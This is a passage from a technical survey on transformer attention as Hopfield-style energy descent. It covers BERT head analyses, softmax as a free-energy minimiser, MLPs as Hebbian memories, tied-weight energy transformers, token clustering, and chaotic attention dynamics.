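Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point when multiple patterns are stored. A pattern that is well separated from the rest has a fixed point close to it. A cluster of patterns that resemble one another but differ from all the others has a fixed point, called a metastable state, near its average. If no pattern stands out, there is a single fixed point near the average of them all. They measure a pattern's separation as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially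 as this separation grows, and for well-separated patterns a single update comes very close to the fixed point.

They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, though the guaranteed number is modest at small sizes. In one of their examples, with 20 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula guarantees only about seven patterns. Their definition of storage also allows the fixed point to differ slightly from the pattern, like the 0.979 above. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaced softmax with functions that can give a pattern a weight of exactly zero, and proved that these networks can retrieve patterns exactly.

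### The heads of BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to classify the attention heads of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens that together received 90% of the attention, and took the median over many texts. They sorted the heads into four classes by the size of this median relative to the total number of tokens.

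| Median number of tokens | With 512 tokens | Where such heads were common |
|---|---|---|
| More than N/2 | More than 256 | Lower layers, especially the first |
| N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Middle layers |
| N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| At most N/32 | At most 16 | Middle layers |

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" concluded that many heads in BERT's lower layers do little more than average over tokens, and suggested replacing them with fixed averaging patterns that ignore the content of the text. In a smaller BERT trained for the paper, heads in the middle layers often switched to attending to few tokens after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the training loss dropped sharply. The paper left open whether the switch was useful or a harmful artefact.

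These counts measure how widely each head spreads its attention in a single step, not which fixed point the head would reach if the update were repeated. For example, with the two patterns above, β = 4 and a query of (0.51, 0.49), the first step gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The count is two, which looks like averaging, but repeating the update would move the state almost all the way to the first pattern.

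A head can also have a low count without retrieving anything useful. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that many heads in the first layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B concentrate their attention on the start-of-text token, which has no meaning of its own. By the BERT count, such a head would appear to retrieve a single pattern. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) applies the same 90% measure to a model that runs its hidden states repeatedly through one block of layers. It treats the measure only as the span of a head's attention, and separately measures attention to the first token, where trained models put attention that a head does not need.

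### What the equivalence leaves out

Santos and colleagues point out that one Hopfield update matches a single-head attention layer with identity matrices in place of the learned projections. Real transformers differ from this simplified layer in ways that matter for an energy description.

Each transformer layer performs only one retrieval step. The next layer has its own matrices and therefore a different energy, so a state with low energy in one layer may not have low energy in the next. This means a proof that repeated updates converge does not apply to a stack of different layers. A transformer also adds the head's output to the hidden state instead of replacing the state with it.

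The energy does not include the value matrix, so a head's output can have higher energy than its query. In the example with β = 4, suppose the value matrix reverses the sign of every vector. The attention weights stay at 0.917 and 0.083, but the output becomes (−0.917, −0.083). Treated as a state, this output has an energy of about 0.50, compared with −0.48 for the query. Values also need not be a function of the keys. Two tokens can have identical keys, and therefore identical weights, but carry different information in their values.

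The proof that the energy decreases assumes that the stored patterns stay fixed while the state moves. In self-attention, the keys act as the stored patterns, and every token supplies a key as well as a query. Updating all the tokens in a layer at once therefore changes each token's energy landscape as well as its position. An energy for all the tokens together has to include each token's role as a key, which adds another term to the gradient.

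### When one step beats full retrieval

A transformer runs the Hopfield network for only one step. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) shows that for some tasks this works better than letting the network settle. In the paper's task, the prompt contains clean samples from an unknown distribution, followed by one more sample with Gaussian noise added. The model has to recover the clean version of that last sample.

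The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible clean samples, weighted by their probability given the noisy one. If the noise has variance σ², a clean sample x has a weight proportional to exp(−|x − s|²/2σ²), where s is the noisy sample. Expanding the square gives |x|² − 2x·s + |s|². If all clean samples have the same length, only the middle term differs, so the weight is proportional to exp(x·s/σ²). The weighted average is then softmax attention with β = 1/σ². Smart and colleagues prove that the attention output converges to the best possible guess as the number of clean samples grows.

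The two-pattern example shows why further steps can increase the error. Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely originals and the noise has variance 1, so β = 1. Given the query (0.8, 0.2), the first pattern has a probability of 0.646. One step gives exactly the best guess, (0.646, 0.354), with an expected squared error of 0.458. Further steps settle at (0.5, 0.5), which discards the evidence in the query and raises the error to 0.5. If the noise variance is 0.25, so β = 4, settling instead puts too much weight on the first pattern. The expected squared error is then 0.153 after one step, 0.160 at the fixed point, and 0.166 for the nearest stored pattern.

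Smart and colleagues also trained single attention layers from random weights on 16-dimensional data, with 500 clean samples per prompt. The samples came from a flat subspace, a sphere or a set of clusters. In all three cases, the trained layer's error was close to the lowest possible, and its learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity. For the clusters, the learned β was about 5, whereas the theory gives 10 for very tight clusters. With matrices of this form, the softmax layer takes one gradient step on a slightly rescaled version of Ramsauer's energy. In a two-dimensional example with heavy noise, repeating the step moved the estimate to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the query.

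This explains well why a network might take a single step on an energy and stop, but the task was designed so that one layer could solve it. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether several layers could solve harder tasks by taking several such steps.

### Softmax as the minimum of a free energy

A different result holds for any query and key matrices but concerns only the attention weights. Fix all the hidden states, and let c₁, c₂, … be one token's attention scores. For any positive weights aⱼ that add up to one, define the free energy

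F(a) = −Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ + T Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ,

where T = 1/β is the temperature. The first term rewards putting weight on high scores, and the second rewards spreading the weight out. Bethencourt de León and Holm prove that softmax strikes the best balance between them, and the main step is short.

Let πⱼ = exp(cⱼ/T)/Z be the softmax weights, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. Then cⱼ = T log πⱼ + T log Z. Substituting this into the free energy, and using the fact that the weights add up to one, gives

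F(a) = −T log Z + T Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/πⱼ).

Only the last sum, called the relative entropy, depends on a. Since log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1, each term aⱼ log(aⱼ/πⱼ) is at least aⱼ − πⱼ. These differences sum to zero, so the relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when every aⱼ equals πⱼ. The softmax weights are therefore the unique minimizer.

For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1, the softmax weights have a free energy of −2.41. Equal weights give −2.10, and putting all the weight on the top token gives −2.00.

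The proof works for any scores, regardless of how the model computed them, so the query and key matrices don't have to be symmetric or related in any way. It also holds for every softmax, including those of an untrained transformer with random weights, so it can't be used to distinguish one trained model from another.

The free energy also doesn't determine how the token states move, because it is defined over attention weights for fixed hidden states. Two heads with the same queries and keys but opposite value matrices have the same weights and the same free energy, yet they push the tokens in opposite directions. To describe how tokens move, Bethencourt de León and Holm have to add a separate rule of motion, in which the tokens have momentum and the attention weights lag behind their softmax values. They prove that a total energy never increases in this system, but the system is not a standard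 transformer.

The free energy is nevertheless related to Ramsauer's energy. Its minimum value, −T log Z, is exactly the log-sum-exp term when the scores are the overlaps xⱼ·s. Ramsauer's energy is therefore the minimum over the weights a of

½ s·s − Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ·s + T Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ.

Minimising this energy over the weights with the state fixed gives the softmax weights, and minimising it over the state with the weights fixed gives s = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ, the weighted average of the keys. A Hopfield update does these two steps in turn. Transformer attention always does the first step, but it then averages values instead of keys, so in general it does not do the second.

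### MLPs as memories without descent

An MLP can also work as a memory, without involving an energy. In their simplest form, the MLPs in today's language models compute Bφ(x), where φ turns the input x into a list of features and B is a matrix. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that any such MLP is exactly equivalent to a Hebbian memory, which stores associations by adding up products of outputs and inputs, much as Hopfield's storage rule does.

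Take F example inputs x₁, …, x_F with outputs yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), and let C be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples. If C is invertible, the memory

H(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀC⁻¹φ(z)

compares the input z with each stored input and adds up the stored outputs, weighted by the match. Since the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is BC, and BCC⁻¹ = B, the memory returns exactly Bφ(z). This identity holds for a random MLP as much as for a trained one, so on its own it is not evidence that a model stores facts this way.

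Garcia and colleagues used the idea to build MLPs that store chosen facts without any training. A fact maps a key vector, such as one for "France", to a value vector, such as one for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. The simplest version uses random matrices for the features and sets B by adding up products of values and key features. The resulting MLP approximates a memory that weights each value by the square of the match between its key and the input. Squaring makes close matches stand out, as higher powers do in the dense memories of Krotov and Hopfield.

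When keys and values point in random directions, this design needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F to store F facts, the best possible growth rate. Inside a transformer, the correct value must also score higher than the others by a clear margin, because the attention layer passes on a slightly noisy key. When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer, its accuracy stayed low until the margin was well above zero.

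Retrieval here goes from key to value in a single pass, without descending an energy landscape, and the output need not resemble the key. Because the facts are stored in a separate module, an engineer can edit them by building a new MLP with the revised facts and swapping it in. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer with synthetic facts about books and their authors. They scored each method on whether the edited facts changed, the other facts stayed the same, and the edits carried over to paraphrased prompts. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the strongest existing method they tested. The swap hardly affected how well the model predicted other text.

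These results used MLPs trained to store the facts, but an MLP built by formula also scored above 0.98. The test setup made swapping easier, though, because the transformer had learned from the start to work with a separate fact-storing MLP. In a pretrained language model, facts may be spread over many layers, and an engineer would first have to find which MLPs to replace and what else they do.

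## When a transformer layer is a descent step

Ramsauer's energy describes updating a single query while the keys stay fixed, but a transformer layer updates all the tokens, which changes their keys too. To account for this, some researchers define one energy for all the tokens together, which requires symmetric weights or an extra term in the update. Others give each token its own energy and hold the rest of the text fixed, which requires only that certain weight matrices match. Ordinary trained models don't fully meet the conditions for either approach.

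### The missing half of the gradient

Let xᵢ be the hidden state of token i, and let Q and K be the query and key matrices of one head. The score that token i gives to token j is then xᵢ·Pxⱼ, where P = QᵀK is the query-key product. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, give the head the energy

E = −(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·Pxⱼ),

where j runs over all tokens except i. This is the log-sum-exp term of Ramsauer's energy, added up over the tokens. It is low when each token's query closely matches the keys of a few others.

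Each state xᵢ enters this energy as a query in its own scores and as a key in everyone else's. If aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i puts on token j, the downhill direction is

−∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼPxⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢPᵀxⱼ.

The sum with aᵢⱼ is ordinary attention with P as the value matrix. The sum with aⱼᵢ moves token i so that its key better matches the queries of the tokens that attend to it. Standard attention lacks the second sum because a token collects information only from the tokens it attends to. In a text generator, the causal mask also rules it out, since the other tokens that attend to token i all come later in the text.

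Without the key term, an update can raise this energy instead of lowering it. Suppose there are two tokens, both at (1, 1), and P has rows (1, −2) and (2, 0). Each token can attend only to the other, so both attention weights are 1, and the energy is −2 times the product of the tokens' first coordinates, which is initially −2. Ordinary attention moves each token in the direction (−1, 2), so a step size of 0.1 takes both to (0.9, 1.2) and raises the energy to −1.62. The key term adds (3, −2), giving a full direction of (2, 0). The same step size then takes both tokens to (1.2, 1) and lowers the energy to −2.88.

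Hoover and colleagues built the Energy Transformer, a network that includes the key term. It replaces the MLP with a Hopfield module, whose output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix. The total energy is the sum of the attention and Hopfield energies. This energy depends on the normalised states, while the update changes the raw ones, but the matrix of derivatives of the normalised states with respect to the raw states is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The total energy therefore never rises in continuous time, or in discrete steps that are small enough.

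The network applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Hoover and colleagues trained it to fill in the hidden half of a photograph's patches in 12 steps. Attention supplied most of the information about the hidden patches in the early steps, and the Hopfield module sharpened them later. The network reproduced textures such as fur well, but sometimes missed global structure, such as a dog's second eye. A version with several blocks had the highest accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks for classifying molecules and proteins. None of these tests involved language. The key term also doubles the computation that attention needs.

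### Tokens as particles on a sphere

With symmetric weights and a different energy, the key term no longer has to be added. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move on a sphere, because normalisation fixes their length. They also treat the layers as continuous time. Each token moves at the velocity Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ, where V is the value matrix, minus any part of this that points off the sphere. With the sign flipped so that lower values are preferred, their interaction energy is

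E = −(1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·Vxⱼ).

Their theorem assumes that the query-key product P is symmetric and that V = P. The score of token j for token i then equals the score of i for j, so a token's two roles contribute equally to the gradient. This cancels the ½, and the downhill direction for token i is

Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·Pxⱼ) Pxⱼ.

Softmax attention is this sum divided by Zᵢ = Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·Pxⱼ). Attention therefore moves each token straight downhill, but at a speed that depends on the token. The combined motion of the tokens is steepest descent in a metric that multiplies the squared displacement of token i by Zᵢ. If vᵢ is the velocity of token i, the energy falls at the rate Σᵢ Zᵢ|vᵢ|². The metric comes directly from the softmax formula and is not chosen afterwards to fit the motion.

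The theorem covers a single head. Several heads would each have their own Zᵢ, so no single rescaling would turn their sum into one gradient. The theorem also assumes that all tokens attend to one another. With a causal mask, a later token attends to an earlier one but not the other way round, so the two contributions no longer match.

### Clusters and slow mergers

When all three matrices are the identity, the interaction energy is lowest with all the tokens at the same point. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement for any β, so a model that ran long enough would lose all differences between its tokens.

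Getting there can take a very long time. If n tokens start at right angles to one another, their common cosine similarity γ stays equal for all pairs and grows at the rate

2 exp(βγ)(1 − γ)((n − 1)γ + 1) / (exp(β) + (n − 1)exp(βγ)).

At the start γ is 0, so the rate is 2/(exp(β) + n − 1). For ten tokens this is 0.17 at β = 1 but 0.00009 at β = 10, because at the higher β each token attends almost entirely to itself. In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues often saw tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merged in pairs over a much longer period. They could not explain these long near-stable phases theoretically. A network with a limited number of layers might stop during one.

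ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, was also tested for clustering. For one Wikipedia paragraph, the cosine similarities between tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and moved further when it was run for 48. This fits the prediction that tokens cluster, though the result comes from a single text.

Clustering is also weak evidence for an energy. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that if V is the identity and all tokens start within one hemisphere, they converge to a single point for any query and key matrices, symmetric or not. Each token moves towards a weighted average of the others, which draws them together whether or not the motion follows a gradient. The hemisphere condition almost always holds for random starting points when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

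*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) later made the gradient-flow description rigorous for continuous distributions of tokens.

### Adding the MLP

The particle model leaves out the MLP. *YuriiFormer* and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) give the MLP a separate energy, which is a sum of one term per token. Each layer takes an attention step on one energy, then an MLP step on the other, but each step can raise the energy that the other lowers.

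Suppose that a hidden state is a single number y, and that in each layer attention takes a gradient step on (y − 1)² and the MLP then takes one on (y + 1)², both with a step size of 0.25. The total energy has its minimum of 2 at y = 0. If the state starts at y = 4, the total is 34 at first and 3.13, 2.01 and 2.14 after the first three layers. It falls quickly while the state is far from the minimum, then rises slightly towards 2.22 as the state approaches y = −1/3.

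Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) proved in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* that, for any two smooth, strongly convex energies and small enough steps, the total energy falls except possibly in a region around its minimum. They then built a transformer to fit this result. Its attention comes from an energy whose main part is −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−½|xᵢ − xⱼ|²), which is low when tokens are close together. This attention is ordinary softmax only if all token vectors have the same length. The weights have to be symmetric, and a single symmetric matrix followed by a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) replaces the MLP. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes this model as a symmetric transformer with shared weights that descends its energy inexactly.

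Yang and colleagues measured this energy in a 12-layer version, using two sentiment datasets and 200 film reviews or sentences from each. On average, the energy fell from each layer to the next, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. The measurement was a useful test because their proof relied on conditions that are hard to check on real data. But the network had the symmetric weights that the theory assumes, so the result is not evidence about ordinary transformers.

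The MLP itself can also drive clustering. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) adds MLPs with fresh random weights at every layer to the particle model. With many layers and wide MLPs, the MLPs act like noise shared by all tokens, giving nearby tokens almost the same push. If this noise is strong enough relative to attention, an interaction energy falls exponentially on average, though it can rise along the way. The result applies to MLPs before training.

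### One energy per token

The key term disappears if only one token moves at a time. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* uses this to derive a whole layer. Let h₁, …, hᵢ be the hidden states of token i and all earlier tokens at the start of the layer. These stay fixed, while x, a copy of hᵢ, moves. For one head, the energy of x is

ε(x) = −τ log Σⱼ exp(x·QᵀKhⱼ/τ),

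where τ is a temperature and j runs from 1 to i, which builds in the causal mask. Differentiating the logarithm gives

∇ε(x) = −Σⱼ aⱼQᵀKhⱼ,

where the aⱼ are the softmax of x·QᵀKhⱼ/τ. At x = hᵢ these are the ordinary attention weights, provided that τ is the square root of the head's dimension. A gradient step of size 1 therefore gives

new hᵢ = hᵢ + Qᵀ Σⱼ aⱼKhⱼ.

In a standard head, V maps each hidden state to a shorter value vector and an output matrix Oᵀ maps the weighted average back to full length:

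new hᵢ = hᵢ + Oᵀ Σⱼ aⱼVhⱼ.

The two updates are identical if V = K and O = Q. For several heads, the total energy is the sum of the heads' energies, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

The query-key product doesn't have to be symmetric. Let Q be the identity, K a quarter turn anticlockwise and τ = 1, with h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1). The keys are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so token 2 has scores of 1 and 0 and attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The step takes it to (−0.27, 1.73) and lowers its energy from −1.31 to −1.94. This energy is concave, so a step of any size lowers it by at least the step size times the squared length of the gradient.

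The same shape means that the energy has no minimum unless every vector QᵀKhⱼ is zero, because moving x further in the direction of any nonzero one lowers the energy without limit. So the energy gives the direction of a step but not where a token would settle. The energy also changes after every layer, even if the weights stay the same, because every token has a new hidden state.

The MLP has a similar derivation. Current language models mostly use a gated MLP, which adds

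D(Gh ∘ σ(Uh))

to the hidden state h. The matrices G and U expand h, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and D maps the result back to the original size. Take the energy

ξ(x) = −(Gh)·φ(Ux),

where φ also acts on each entry and Gh stays fixed while x moves. By the chain rule, its gradient is −Uᵀ(Gh ∘ φ′(Ux)). A step of size 1 from x = h therefore adds Uᵀ(Gh ∘ φ′(Uh)), which is the gated MLP if D = Uᵀ and σ is the derivative of φ. Unlike the attention energy, this one can curve upwards, because the entries of Gh can be positive or negative. A full step can then overshoot and raise it.

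### What tying the weights costs

The same paper tested these ties in Llama-style language models with 86 to 162 million parameters. It trained each tied model on as many tokens as its standard counterpart and compared their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

Tying attention cut its parameters by about half and raised perplexity only slightly. Tied MLPs have about two-thirds of the usual parameters and did worse than standard ones. Widening them to restore the parameter count made them slightly better than standard MLPs but required more computation.

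Taking two gradient steps per layer instead of one improved both the attention and the MLP. Two-step attention could beat standard attention while using fewer parameters, though the two-step MLP still fell short of the standard one. Applying an ordinary layer twice brought little or no benefit, so the gain did not come just from extra computation. Three or more steps gave no consistent further gain. Models built entirely from two-step layers trained stably and reached perplexities close to those of standard models. At 256 million parameters, they did better than the standard model, with two extra layers to make up for some of the missing parameters.

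In a smaller experiment on synthetic curve-fitting data, the gains from extra steps level off. On the smoothest curves, a tied MLP with 22,660 parameters had a test error of 0.0119 with one step, 0.0092 with two, 0.0086 with four and 0.0088 with eight. A standard gated MLP with 33,940 parameters had an error of 0.0122.

These experiments are good evidence that the ties do little harm at this scale. But the researchers imposed the ties before training, so the results are not evidence that an untied model lowers such an energy.

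*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same attention step, also with the other tokens fixed, as happens when a model generates text and keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. It constrains the weights less, because in each head the combined matrix OᵀV only has to be a positive multiple of QᵀK, so V and K can differ. The version based on squared distances also requires queries and keys to have the same fixed length.

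Ren and colleagues then replaced the plain gradient step with faster optimisation methods. The best of these, Nesterov's method, adds momentum and computes each step from a point slightly ahead of the current one. A 160-million-parameter model using it needed 15.7% fewer training tokens to match the loss that standard attention reached after 3 billion. But these models learned their value matrices freely, so the attention output was generally not the gradient of the proposed energy. So an optimisation method can inspire a better architecture even when the layers do not descend the energy that motivated it.

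### Which conditions ordinary models meet

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measured the symmetry of the query-key product in many trained models. It found much more symmetry in encoders such as BERT, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides, than in text generators such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. According to the paper, this is because an encoder learns to predict each word of a pair from the other, whereas a generator only learns to predict later words from earlier ones. Text generators, the models people most want to steer, are therefore further than encoders from meeting the condition in the particle theorem.

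Making the query and key matrices equal would guarantee symmetry. But *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that token i would then be exactly as relevant to token j as j is to i, while looking up information in a text usually needs a direction. Other kinds of sharing reduce performance less. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) combined shared projections with shared heads in models of 300 million parameters, which cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 96.9% while raising perplexity by less than 5%.

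Without such a constraint, there is little reason to expect training to produce the ties. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of language, that any value matrix can be the right one for a given query-key matrix, depending on the language, and calls tied values "the exception".

Position encoding causes another mismatch. Llama and many other models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. In causal energy minimization, these rotations would also appear in the gradient, so the value a token passes on would depend on which token was receiving it. Standard models do not rotate values. The tied models instead used ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty does not depend on x, so it changes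 the attention weights but not the form of the gradient.

The table compares these conditions with ordinary trained transformers. (Next-token models with per-token energies, such as NRGPT, are built to satisfy their own conditions.)

| Condition | Where it applies | Do ordinary trained models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric query-key product | The particle theorem; Yang and colleagues | No, though encoders come closer than text generators |
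| Tied attention matrices | V = QᵀK in the particle theorem; V = K and O = Q in causal energy minimization; OᵀV a positive multiple of QᵀK for Ren and colleagues | No, unless the designer imposes it |
| Tied MLP matrices | The Energy Transformer; causal energy minimization | No, unless the designer imposes it |
| A single head | The particle theorem; the other energies can add up several heads | No, almost all have several |
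| Same weights at every layer | Any claim that one fixed energy falls through the whole network | Rarely; ALBERT and looped models do |
| Small steps | The Energy Transformer and the particle theorem; the tied MLP, but not tied attention | Not in general, because nothing in the design keeps the steps small enough |
| No causal mask | The particle theorem and the energy of the Energy Transformer; per-token energies allow a mask | Encoders do, text generators do not |
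| Position encoding that only shifts the scores | Causal energy minimization | Models with ALiBi do, models with rotary encoding do not |

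## When no energy function exists

The conditions in the previous section are sufficient for an energy but not necessary, so a transformer that breaks them might still have one. However, there is a proof that one simple model of attention has no energy. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) studies three tokens that move on an ellipse under a single attention head. The query, key and value matrices stay fixed over time but are otherwise unrestricted. As in the particle model of Geshkovski and colleagues, continuous time replaces the layers, and the ellipse stands in for normalisation.

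### A cycle of three tokens

A change of coordinates turns the ellipse into a circle, so a single angle θᵢ gives the position of token i. Let uᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) be that position and vᵢ = (−sin θᵢ, cos θᵢ) the direction of anticlockwise motion. The angle changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = vᵢ · A Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ,

where the aᵢⱼ are the attention weights and A is the effective value matrix, meaning the value matrix in the new coordinates.

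Suppose all three tokens start at the same point u. Their weighted average is u whatever the weights, so they all move at the same rate, v · Au, and stay together. This rate is zero only where Au is parallel to u, which makes u a real eigenvector of A. If A has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, it has no real eigenvectors, so the rate is never zero. The tokens therefore keep turning in one direction and return to their starting point after each time interval of 2π/κ.

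When the state moves around a cycle, as in the rotation in the background section, no strict Lyapunov function exists, because it would have to decrease along the whole cycle and still return to its starting value. Changing the metric doesn't help, because steepest descent under any metric lowers the energy whenever the state moves.

For example, let A have the rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± i, so κ = 1 and a lap takes 2π. The rule of motion becomes

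dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ[cos(θⱼ − θᵢ) + 0.5 sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)].

When the tokens coincide, every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so the tokens turn at one radian per unit of time. When they are slightly apart, the weights are all close to 1/3, and token i moves at a rate of about 1 + 0.5(m − θᵢ), where m is the average angle. Tokens ahead of the average slow down and those behind it speed up. Each lap multiplies the gaps between tokens by exp(−π), or about 0.043, so the cycle attracts nearby states. In general, the cycle attracts nearby states if a is positive and repels them if a is negative, whatever the query and key matrices.

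A weaker Lyapunov function can still exist. One example is the spread of the three angles, which never rises near this cycle. But the spread is zero everywhere on the cycle, so it doesn't indicate where on the circle the tokens are.

The argument extends to any number of tokens in any number of dimensions. Identical tokens always move together, and a value matrix with a pair of complex eigenvalues has a plane in which they can circle forever. This does not contradict the gradient-flow theorem in the previous section, because symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. Large matrices that are not constrained to be symmetric usually have some complex eigenvalues. However, tokens may have to start in exactly the right plane to follow the cycle, so typical tokens will not necessarily circle.

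### Chaos and Lyapunov exponents

Mireles James also simulated cases where the shared cycle repels the tokens, using a value matrix with rows (−0.05, −2.3) and (2.3, −0.05) and an asymmetric query-key matrix. At β = 0.1, the motion appeared to combine two rhythms without repeating exactly. At β = 0.55, some starting points led to a cycle in which the tokens stayed apart, and at β = 1.25 the motion appeared chaotic.

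Lyapunov exponents, which share only a name with Lyapunov functions, measure this kind of behaviour. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart and the gap between them changes roughly as exp(λt) over a long run, then λ is a Lyapunov exponent. Small differences grow when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. Gaps in different directions can change at different rates, so a system has as many exponents as dimensions.

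At β = 1.25, the three exponents were about 0.11, 0 and −0.31. At the rate given by the first, a tiny error grows tenfold every 21 units of time. The zero exponent describes a shift along the path itself, which neither grows nor shrinks on average. The exponents add up to −0.20, so a small cloud of starting points loses volume even while it stretches. The tokens therefore settle onto an attractor, but their position on it soon becomes unpredictable.

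In a larger simulation, Mireles James combined 20 such groups into a system of 60 tokens. One head attended within each group, and a second head attended to the other groups, with its output multiplied by 0.1. Of the 60 exponents, the simulation computed the largest 40, and 26 of these exceeded 0.01 in runs from two starting points. Without the second head, each group would contribute one such exponent, for a total of 20. Connecting the groups therefore added six directions in which errors grow.

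Connections can also remove chaos. In a two-group system, Mireles James replaced the two heads with a single softmax that gave tokens in the other group a tenth of their usual weight. The positive exponents disappeared, and the tokens appeared to settle into a regular cycle. These results on chaos are numerical, though it has been proved that the shared cycle exists.

### How close trained models come

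These simulated systems differ greatly from a trained transformer. Their tokens have two dimensions instead of thousands, and there is no MLP or causal mask. Mireles James chose the matrices by hand and kept them constant, while each layer of a typical language model has its own. The exponents for the 60-token system are averages over 16,000 units of time, but a language model has at most a few hundred layers, so it may finish before a small error has grown much. The proof shows that attention does not always descend an energy, but it doesn't show whether trained models cycle or behave chaotically.

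The weights of trained models provide some evidence. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. Saponati and colleagues compared the sizes of these parts in each layer's query-key product. Their symmetry score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one, and close to 0 for a large random one. The matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2, 0), which raised the energy in the previous section's example, scores −0.78. The table gives the median score across layers for some of their models.

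| Model | Type | Median symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | Encoder | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Text generator | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Text generator | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text generator | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Text generator | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Text generator | 0.00 |

By this measure, the matrices in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are no more symmetric than random ones. Even ALBERT's are well short of the exact symmetry that the particle theorem requires. When Saponati and colleagues initialized encoders with exactly symmetric matrices, the matrices lost some of that symmetry during training, though they stayed more symmetric than those in encoders initialized the usual way.

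A low score rules out the known energy function but not every possible one. The value matrix matters more for cycles, because it alone determines whether identical tokens circle or settle. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) computed the eigenvalues of the value matrices in a trained ALBERT model. In most heads, the eigenvalue with the largest real part was real. This eigenvalue determines where a token ends up if it moves under its own value vector alone, so in most heads such a token would come to rest rather than circle.

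### Settling without a shared energy

Karagodin and colleagues focused on the causal mask, which removes the gradient structure of the particle model even when the matrices are symmetric. The mask also makes the motion easier to analyse, because the first token moves independently of the others. If a single complex pair of the value matrix's eigenvalues has the largest real part, the first token ends up circling from almost any starting point, and the later tokens are influenced by a token that keeps moving.

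If the value matrix is the identity, the first token stays still. Karagodin and colleagues proved that all the other tokens then converge to it from almost every starting arrangement, for any query and key matrices. The proof takes the tokens in order and shows that once the earlier tokens have gathered near the first, they pull the next one in.

When the query and key matrices are also the identity, each token moves downhill on its own energy, but that energy can still rise because earlier tokens move too. For a token on a circle with β = 1, the energy is minus the sum of exp(cos d − 1) over all earlier tokens, where d is the angle to the earlier token. If three tokens start evenly spaced around the circle, token 3 has an initial energy of −0.45 and is momentarily still, because the other two pull it equally in opposite directions. Only token 1 pulls on token 2, so token 2 moves towards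 token 1 and away from token 3, which raises token 3's energy.

Even without a shared energy, one can predict where clusters form. In a simulation with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, Karagodin and colleagues saw seven clusters by time 150, which had barely moved by time 500. Tokens that started more than half a radian from every earlier token stayed almost still and collected later tokens around them. The tokens' starting positions and order are enough to identify these centres, though the centres did not account for every cluster. Karagodin and colleagues proved that well-separated tokens of this kind stay nearly still for a long time, but not that they attract the others quickly enough to form the clusters.

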